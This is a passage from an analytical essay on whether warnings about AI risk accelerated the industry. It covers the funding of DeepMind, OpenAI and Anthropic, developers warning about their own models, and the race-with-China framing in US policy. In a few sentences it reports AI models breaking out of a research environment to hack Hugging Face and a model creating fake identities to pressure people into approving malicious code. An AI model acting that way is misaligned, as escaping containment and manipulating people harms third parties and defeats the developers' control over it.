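Most of the investors Hassabis approached in 2010 declined to fund DeepMind, according to Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026). The essay, by an angel investor, quotes Hassabis's later remark that finding the first money was "very hard". DeepMind had no product and no revenue. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis there to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky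 hosted the conference and Thiel funded it, according to the database LittleSis.

Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis talked to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house about chess and the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel, a keen player, agreed to meet DeepMind's founders the next day. In December 2010 his firm, Founders Fund, invested $2.3 million for nearly half of the company, according to Blockworks. Hassabis later called Thiel DeepMind's first "major" investor, Pulse Nigeria reports.

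So Altman was right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded, at least by making an introduction. How much the introduction mattered is less clear. Hassabis told the New York Times he had prepared for the meeting for a year, which suggests he had already picked Thiel out and would have looked for another way to reach him. But a founder with good alternatives doesn't usually sell nearly half his company for $2.3 million. If Thiel had said no, DeepMind might have started much later or not at all.

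None of these accounts suggests that Thiel invested because he was afraid of AI. The Summit seems to have mattered because it brought together people who already believed AGI was possible, and in 2010 they were hard to find anywhere else. Some had come because of the danger and others because of the promise, but an ambitious founder could raise money from either group. Thiel's fund held about 27% of DeepMind when Google bought the company. By contrast, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much research on AI safety, has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1%.

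### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which put an AGI project inside one of the world's richest companies. That summer Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the Oxford race model, published *Superintelligence*, a book about how such a project could end in catastrophe. O'Sullivan complains that it contained no technical AI research, yet it became required reading in Silicon Valley. Musk recommended it on Twitter and said AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

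At first Musk responded as a campaigner for caution would have hoped, giving $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on keeping AI safe. That December, he, Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI.

Altman's writing from 2015 shows how his concern about AI led him to start OpenAI. In February he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

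In his email, Altman states both beliefs assumed in Karnofsky's story, that AI is coming anyway and that it matters who builds it. The email is better evidence than his 2023 post because he wrote it before the company existed, when he had no reason to try to embarrass a critic. Musk's fear of DeepMind appears in the same set of documents. In September 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that both Musk and the others at OpenAI were worried that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship.

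Of the three companies, OpenAI therefore has the best documented link between a warning and a decision to build. Yudkowsky's role is less clear. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's ideas, so Yudkowsky influenced Musk and Altman at least indirectly, but the 2015 emails do not show that he was "critical" to the decision. Altman and Musk also had ordinary reasons to compete with Google, as ambitious men in the same business.

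Even without the warnings, somebody would probably have founded another well-funded AI start-up, because by 2015 machine learning was making rapid progress and large companies were competing to hire the best researchers. A non-profit aimed at AGI, with donors who expected no return, seems much less likely. The laboratory's original donors would have had little reason to fund it if they hadn't thought the stakes were enormous, and the $30 million grant from Karnofsky's foundation also came from people who were worried about AI.

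Musk responded to what he read about AI's dangers by funding both safety research and an AI developer. He gave $10 million for safety research and, by OpenAI's account, less than $45 million in all to OpenAI. OpenAI also promised to do safety research, so not all of the larger sum should count as funding for faster development.

Musk later repeated the pattern. In early 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *AI #2* that Musk had "freaked out about AI again" and was planning another company, this time to compete with OpenAI. Mowshowitz begged him not to start it. Musk announced xAI that July, a few months after signing a public letter in support of a pause in AI development.

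### The researchers who left for Anthropic

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in 2021 after a bitter dispute. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Dario Amodei and his co-founders fundamentally disagreed with Sam Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the risk that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei also distrusted Altman, partly because Altman had not been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. People who fall out with their employer often start a rival firm, so some of these researchers might have left even if they had not feared extinction. But because they feared AI, they saw Altman's conduct as a danger to humanity, when they might otherwise have seen it as normal for a Silicon Valley executive.

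By then Amodei's circle had done much to speed up AI, which Hao traces to their safety research. In 2017 one of his teams was working on a safety technique, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's outputs and the AI learns to produce what they prefer. The researchers began by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips, but Amodei wanted to try the technique on something that could discuss human values. He told Hao in 2019, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with." The existing model, GPT-1, was too weak for this, so he and other safety researchers helped train larger ones.

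OpenAI had warned about the dangers of GPT-2, and a still larger model could make those dangers worse. Amodei therefore argued, and Altman agreed, that the company should increase its lead over competitors by scaling up as fast as possible and not releasing the result immediately. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips at once, when researchers called a model large if they had trained it on a few dozen. Aschenbrenner published the same argument for a healthy lead five years later. One weakness of the argument, which the Oxford model couldn't represent, is that rivals respond.

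Hao reports that after OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook pressed their managers for the resources to build large language models, and Chinese technology companies took more interest. Amodei's team wanted time for safety work, but it had also published its *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used in training. Critics say that publishing them showed competitors how to catch up.

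Safety-minded investors then put money into Anthropic's first round, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. Tallinn has answered the criticism by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most of the alternative worlds he can imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. He is defending his own investment, but the argument is believable, since other founders from OpenAI have raised venture capital.

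If Tallinn is right, the warnings brought Anthropic little money that it couldn't have found elsewhere. They may have helped more by attracting investors whose involvement signaled approval. Tallinn grants that having investors known for their concern about safety may have helped with early recruiting, though he is unsure. Wei Dai, another long-standing participant in these debates, turned down a chance to invest, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

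This kind of recruitment has continued. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the beginning of 2019, announced when he left that he would join Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. The job he describes is about how the AI should behave, so counting his move only as a gain in talent for a developer because of the warnings would be too simple. Defenders of such moves also argue that if everyone worried about AI refused to work at the leading companies, those companies would hire less worried people, and the technology would arrive only slightly later.

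### How much sooner did AI arrive?

The strongest case against the early warnings is that the companies they inspired did something nobody else was about to do. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Yet Hao reports that even after GPT-3, Google's leaders declined a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT threatened the business. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China would have received $1 billion to develop a technology without a clear idea of its use. She concludes that only OpenAI had the necessary combination, which included billionaire backers, Altman's skill at raising money and an unusual ideology. The warnings helped to create that ideology and attract some of the backers.

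Some critics guess that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years earlier. They don't offer a calculation, and a rough one suggests that their guess may be too high. In October 2018 Google's largest well-known language model, BERT, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A year later Google's T5 had 11 billion, about 32 times as many. GPT-3 had 175 billion, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. At Google's pace from BERT to T5, a tenfold increase would have taken about eight months. In April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Google presented a model three times the size of GPT-3.

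This calculation has a serious weakness, since Google may have moved as fast as it did partly because OpenAI was competing with it. The calculation also covers only model size. Google could have trained a huge model without releasing it, whereas ChatGPT started the boom because anyone could use it. So OpenAI may have brought the technology forward by months and the investment boom by years.

People who defend the early warnings point to causes of AI's growth that had nothing to do with the warnings. Engineers first designed the chips for video games, the training text came from the web, and the transformer began as a tool for translation. The largest investments came once there were products to sell. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, by O'Sullivan's figure, which is more than 5,000 times what Thiel's firm first paid for its share of DeepMind. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the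 Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or played down the risk of extinction. If fear of superintelligence drew capital into AI, we would expect people who hold that fear to run the companies that spend the most.

However, the sceptical companies were reacting to products that the believers had built, which weakens this point. The same article uses private conversations and old statements to argue that the founders of AI companies sincerely fear extinction. This counts against the suspicion that their warnings are just marketing, but it also makes it more plausible that fear led them to found the companies, as critics of the early warnings claim.

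The defenders' better argument is that the same warnings created the field of AI safety. Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, companies might have built AGI a little later, with almost nobody studying how to control it. The results are also hard to sort into benefits and harms. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was a safety technique, but it also turned language models into polite assistants that companies could sell.

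No one appears to have measured either effect. No published survey covers what drew the early employees of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to their jobs. Nor has anyone estimated how much of the companies' first capital came from people worried about AI, or how many safety researchers would have entered the field without the warnings.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. If there was a 50% chance each year that another group would start a project like OpenAI's, removing the warnings would have delayed such a project by two years on average. If the chance was 20%, the average delay would have been five years. Tallinn's view of Anthropic implies a high yearly chance for that company, while Hao's view of OpenAI implies a low one, and both could be right. Tallinn says the world doesn't look obviously better to him if he had declined to invest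 in Anthropic, though a difference may still emerge. He adds that AI safety grantmakers often debate whether a grant will do good or harm.

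## When a developer says its own model is dangerous

The founders of these companies first warned about AI in general. Since 2019 they have also warned about particular models they had just built.

A developer that warns that its AI model is dangerous is often advertising it too, because the danger comes from something the model does well. If the developer announces that its new model can break into well-protected computers, banks and hospitals learn that they need better defences, but customers also learn that the model is very good with software, and rivals learn that such a model is possible. The developer can't easily report the hazard without advertising the capability, because the same fact lies behind both. By contrast, a manufacturer's warning usually makes its product less attractive. If a carmaker announces that its brakes may fail, it is admitting a defect, and buyers stay away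 until it has fixed the brakes.

Some warnings are less flattering, such as an admission that a model makes up facts or ignores instructions. Those are defects in the carmaker's sense, but the three cases below were mainly about what a model could do.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed ways people might misuse such a model, including fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the code, and released a much smaller version and a technical paper.

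The same post made GPT-2 sound impressive. OpenAI claimed "unprecedented quality" for the model's text samples and included a table of the records it had set on language tests. The company explained that GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and trained on more than ten times the data, and said it expected further gains from more data and computing power. OpenAI ended the post by inviting people excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs. A rival could learn from the post that making language models bigger improved them, without seeing any of the withheld files.

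OpenAI was also candid about the model's limits. GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics it wrote reasonable text only about half the time. It scored 70.7% on one test of common sense, a record for a machine, but people score over 92%. These limits did not make the model famous, and six months later MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still introduced it as "so good at generating fake news" that OpenAI had decided not to release it.

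Researchers disagreed about the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, while *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published a day after the announcement, argued for release. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, and they had some reason to, because OpenAI had given a demonstration version to a few chosen news outlets, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

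OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes how differently other groups had reacted by then. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own model, Grover, in stages. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish his copy. Two researchers at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model by August. The announcement seems to have encouraged both caution and imitation, though many of the imitators might have copied a result this strong even if OpenAI had never mentioned danger.

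Solaiman and colleagues also looked for misuse. They found none in public forums, but they did find people discussing it, and they believed media attention to the announcement had prompted the discussion. This is an *attention hazard*, in which pointing out a danger draws the interest of people who would otherwise have overlooked it. It did little harm in this case, since the people discussing misuse showed no sign of having the skills to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

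Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, five months after the warning. The model itself could also have prompted the investment, and Microsoft had good commercial reasons to want a large customer for its data centres.

The warning later became an argument against caution. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the staged release had been sensible and that many security experts had thanked the company for it. Nolan reports that Brundage feared OpenAI was building a case for shipping its models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Karnofsky had worried that people who misunderstand a danger would decide too early that it had passed, and GPT-2 shows how a premature warning can have the same result.

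### Claude Mythos Preview

Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had signed the GPT-2 announcement. In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on its plan for restricted access, claimed that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

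Anthropic withheld the model from the public and offered it to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

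As a safety measure this makes sense, since defenders get a head start. It would also have made a good sales campaign. The partners were some of the largest buyers of software in the world, and Anthropic published a price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also released a 244-page account of the model's abilities, which, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first such document it had published for a model it wasn't selling to the public. And Anthropic explained that the hacking skill was a direct result of general skill at understanding and modifying software, a skill rivals were already working on.

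Governments responded within days. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to Washington on 7 April. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, and Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying it was meant to make sure the bankers knew about the cyber risks. The European Union was reportedly in talks with Anthropic. A news report that Low (2026) reposted described Wall Street and government officials as "captivated".

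Sam Altman was more critical. On a podcast, he compared Anthropic to somebody who builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to ordinary customers, with safeguards that block requests in areas such as hacking and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the company's approach a "race to the top", in which it would offer the technology and the guardrails together.

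### GPT-6 Astra

Four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI issued a similar warning. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and specifies in advance which precautions each level requires. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It had come to this view only the night before. It told a journalist first, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

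The warning was more believable because other OpenAI models had broken out of a research environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the attack and the early results on Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. By then, the company had paused parts of its training for two weeks.

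On 1 September OpenAI stopped hedging and said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would limit the release because of concerns about hacking. Two days later the company released the model with extra protections. The opening of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) signals both capability and danger. It calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and the next sentence says it is the company's first to reach Critical.

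OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so nobody can track investors' daily reactions to such a statement, but delays are easier to measure.

| Model | First warning | What the developer held back | Wider release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | Full model, training data and code | November 2019 | 9 months |
| Mythos Preview | Early April 2026 | Access, except for chosen organisations | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 with safeguards | 2 months |
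| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Release, until safeguards were stronger | 3 September 2026 | 27 days |

The delays became shorter even though the hazards the companies described became much worse. Better safeguards may explain part of this. A developer can't recall a model like GPT-2 once people have downloaded it, but Fable 5 and Astra run on computers where the developer can block a request. Competition may also explain part of it. Whatever the reasons, announcing that a model was dangerous didn't delay its release for long.

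### The charge of marketing by fear

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the problem its best-known name, *criti-hype*, in a 2021 essay. The term describes criticism that accepts promoters' exaggerated claims about a technology but predicts terrible results instead of wonderful ones. The audience hears from both sides that the technology is enormously powerful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. The company tells investors that it can make people buy almost anything, and a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds confirms that sales pitch.

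Vinsel was writing about outside critics, but when an AI company warns about its own model, the promoter and the critic are the same people. Vice extended his argument to this case in an interview with him, suggesting that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". But the argument works only if the claim is exaggerated. If Meta really could control minds, saying so would be useful reporting, even if it pleased Meta's investors.

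In June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made a broader charge, that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations". It argued that this helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Nature attributed these concerns to AI researchers and ethicists it had spoken to, who were better placed to describe the debate in their own field than to know why a ministry or an investment fund spends its money. The investment boom had also begun with ChatGPT, several months before the industry's open letters about extinction.

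The following month, Huw Price and Matthew Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), asking what the consequences would be if we ignored the danger and turned out to be wrong. Their point is a good reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't address *Nature*'s claim about competition, because a warning can be worth giving and still make countries compete harder.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). *Regulatory capture* here means frightening a government into rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Small (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics made the same accusation about Mythos.

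In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker made almost the opposite complaint. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes him as worried that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, increasing opposition to data centres and endangering American leadership. Amodei replied, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), that people distrust AI mainly because they have distrusted companies and governments for decades. He also said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden the leading developers and spare smaller ones.

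These critics make conflicting claims about what the warnings do. Nature argued that talk of doom weakens the case for regulation, while Sacks thinks it will lead to too much of it. If Baker is right, the warnings slow AI down. Each could be partly right about a different audience, since a statement that frightens a town out of hosting a data centre might also persuade a bank to buy the product. But few of these critics are neutral. Altman competes with Anthropic, Baker invests in technology, and Sacks was defending his own government's policy.

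### Testing the charge

A warning can be both sincere and good for business, so evidence about a founder's motives is little help in judging it. It is more useful to ask whether the hazard was real and whether announcing it changed anything.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of what the companies claimed. A study by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found that readers judged GPT-2's news articles genuine nearly as often as real New York Times articles. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code, according to a news report on the website of U.S. Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This finding supports the claim that Mythos is dangerous, but it doesn't confirm the claim about thousands of flaws.

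The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence about Astra, even though Astra took no part in it. According to Fortune, OpenAI says Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. If weaker models have already broken into a real company, a claim that the next model is better at doing so is credible.

The attack also strengthens the case against silence. One of the models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI hadn't even named it. If a company said nothing about a dangerous model until it was ready to sell it, regulators would learn nothing and outsiders would be unprepared for the period when the model could already harm them. Hassett said the meeting with the bankers was held because they needed to know what was coming, and they could hardly have prepared for Mythos if Anthropic had kept quiet.

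OpenAI also lost training time over its warnings, and Anthropic gave up two months of general sales. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, written for people in public relations, observes that limited access can make a product seem more important but also exposes the company to regulators. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5. If Anthropic's own account of the Mythos models contributed to this, any publicity it brought the company was expensive.

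However, some of these costs are hard to tell from ordinary business spending. Software companies often offer free use to attract customers, and $100 million in credits for many of the world's largest firms might have been a bargain even if Mythos had been harmless.

People who make the charge sometimes point to what happened to revenue after the April warning, but revenue was already growing fast and the later figures show no jump. Kahn cites a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. On these figures, the rate rose by about $8 billion a month in the five months to May, which include the warning, and by about $6 billion a month in the three months after that.

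They can't rule out an effect either, because the warning falls inside the first period. Kahn's newsletter gives strong demand for coding tools as part of the explanation. Anthropic says better coding skill also produced the hacking ability it warned about, so the same improvement may have led to both the revenue and the warning. A fairer test would compare Mythos with an equally strong model launched without any mention of danger, and would track customers who had heard the warning.

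### When somebody else does the measuring

If the problem is that a company benefits from calling its own model dangerous, an obvious remedy is to have someone else report the hazard. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes their *time horizons*. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours has a time horizon of two hours. METR has no model to sell, and its measurements help governments judge how soon AI systems might do long and dangerous tasks without supervision.

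The same measurements could also encourage a race. A time horizon is a single number that rises with each generation of models, so investors can extrapolate the trend to estimate when AI might replace a week of an engineer's work, and developers can see how far behind they are. If the race models are right, the effect of publishing time horizons would depend partly on how close the race turned out to be.

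No experiment supports this argument. Developers already publish their own test results, so METR may tell rivals little that they wouldn't have learned within days. A careful outside measurement can even show that a company's claims are exaggerated. But investors have more reason to believe a figure from METR than one from the company, which would make METR's figure more effective as both a warning and an advertisement.

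An independent evaluator therefore helps most with the suspicion that a warning is exaggerated. It does less about the advertisement, which a true warning contains too. A few other changes might weaken that part:

- The developer can keep the warning apart from the sales material. The GPT-2 post would have told the public just as much about misuse without its last line about jobs, and the Glasswing page didn't need a price.
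- It can leave out the method. Officials and defenders need to know what a model can do and what they should repair. They rarely need to know that the developer got there by using ten times as much data.
- It can put the model's failures and its safeguards next to its abilities. OpenAI did describe GPT-2's failures, but journalists still wrote about a machine too good at fake news to release, so the limits probably have to be in the first sentence.
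- It can fix its thresholds in advance, as OpenAI did with Critical. The company then has less freedom to become alarmed when it suits its marketing. But "first to reach Critical" can still sound like a record.

None of these would stop people from concluding that a company's best model is remarkable when the company refuses to sell it, however modestly the company words the announcement.

Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories talk to each other before they publish, because OpenAI had not known in 2019 how soon others would build something like GPT-2. Such talks would keep a warning away from investors and the press, but would give it directly to the competitors best able to act on it.

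## When AI risk is presented as a matter of national security

Warnings from AI companies also reach governments, as the bankers' meeting about Mythos showed. Karnofsky was most worried about national security officials as an audience, but many advocates have sought them out anyway because few others in government can act as fast or spend as much.

*Securitisation* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures and secrecy seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in their late-1990s book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Guo and Zhang (2026) explain in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that, on this theory, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody successfully frames it as an existential threat, not because it meets an objective condition. The threat may still be real, but somebody has to persuade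 the government of it, and that person has some choice about how to describe it.

The threat from AI could be a system that escapes human control, a careless company, or a foreign state that builds the technology first. Guo and Zhang compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China by measuring which terms often appear within 15 words of each other. In the European documents, the best-connected term was "high risk", and the most influential was "conformity assessment", a check on whether a product meets the rules. The EU responded to the threat with compliance requirements, so a government can treat AI as a threat without joining a race.

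In the American documents, "safety" tended to appear near "robustness" and "reliability", and none of the leading terms referred to a foreign rival. But anyone who studied only the published documents would have missed how differently officials talked in private. Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

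Presenting AI as a security matter gets advocates the attention of senior officials and a chance at their budgets. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Some measures may be impossible to win any other way. It is hard to imagine, for example, the United States banning sales of its best chips to a huge market because of a theory about machines escaping control.

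However, security officials habitually keep secrets, and Rendall and colleagues expect that secrecy in an AI race would make it harder to debate the risks in public. Officials also spend their careers dealing with adversaries, so a warning that *nobody* could control a superintelligence easily becomes a warning that the adversary would control it. The goal then becomes to stay ahead of the adversary, who would seem to benefit from the slowdown that most of the people giving warnings wanted.

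### How the American race story grew

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic describing a contest at least as consequential as the space race. China's plan did imply competition, since leading the world means overtaking somebody, but leading an industry is a different goal from being first to AGI.

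According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017, when OpenAI was less than two years old, that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official came to believe that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Two years earlier, Altman had made much the same argument to Musk about Google.

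In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for China's progress. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties with AI companies and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A WIRED report cited by Transformer traces the key work to a handful of people. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission and had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and his co-authors wrote their race model. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how policy shifted in these years from preventing anyone from misusing advanced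 AI to focusing on China, as a state that might misuse AI or get to AGI first.

Interest in AGI grew after ChatGPT. Transformer identifies three ideas that spread among officials: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance. That phrase comes from writing that warned about AI risk. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong post, Nick Bostrom coined it in *Superintelligence*, the book that Altman and Musk recommended.

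Money from people worried about catastrophe also helped the ideas spread. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's foundation, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that influenced the administration. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder, so it had little reason to exaggerate the foundation's role.

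In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that superintelligence would decide the balance of power. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy so that the United States could stay ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

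Karnofsky's imaginary friend wanted a race because he had understood only half of the message. Aschenbrenner understood the whole message and took the danger of losing control seriously, but still concluded that America had to go faster. This suggests that explaining the danger more fully would not always prevent step 4.

Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, the businesses that would profit from the build-out he had called for. It reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion by the time of Transformer's 2026 article. His warning about national survival was therefore also an investment thesis, and he now has a financial reason not to change his mind. The investments don't show that he was insincere, since anyone who believed his forecast would want to own such companies.

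Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, as mentioned at the start, that America create a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had reportedly said that China had an AGI Manhattan Project.

The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, and David Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order. The first line of the administration's AI Action Plan, released that summer, says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan calls for removing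 regulatory barriers, discouraging state laws on AI and speeding up government purchases, especially by the Pentagon.

By this time several senior officials no longer believed that AGI was imminent, the premise that had driven Biden's policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet officials still talked about winning. For Sacks, that meant that the world would run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues quote a more recent version from Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The race framing thus remained in use after these officials had dropped the belief that made it urgent, and it had lost most of its connection with the danger of AI.

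### Many requests, one story

People have used the race with China to ask for very different things. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, and Transformer have collected many examples, including these:

| Speaker | Claim | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Restrictions would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
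| Alexandr Wang | China was spending three times as much as America on AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Dario Amodei | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser controls on chip exports |
| Campaign against SB 1047, 2024 | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety tests |
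| OpenAI, 2025 | China's ruling party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Faster data centre construction, looser copyright rules, relief from state laws |

Amodei and Nvidia want opposite policies on chips, yet both say their policy would help America win. People can use the same argument to justify almost any request except one to slow down.

SB 1047, a California bill that responded fairly directly to warnings about AI risk, would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because of China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though this doesn't show that the argument about China persuaded him. The episode was awkward for people worried about catastrophe, because some of them had spent years telling Washington that it must not let China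 get ahead, and their opponents were now using the same argument against a safety bill.

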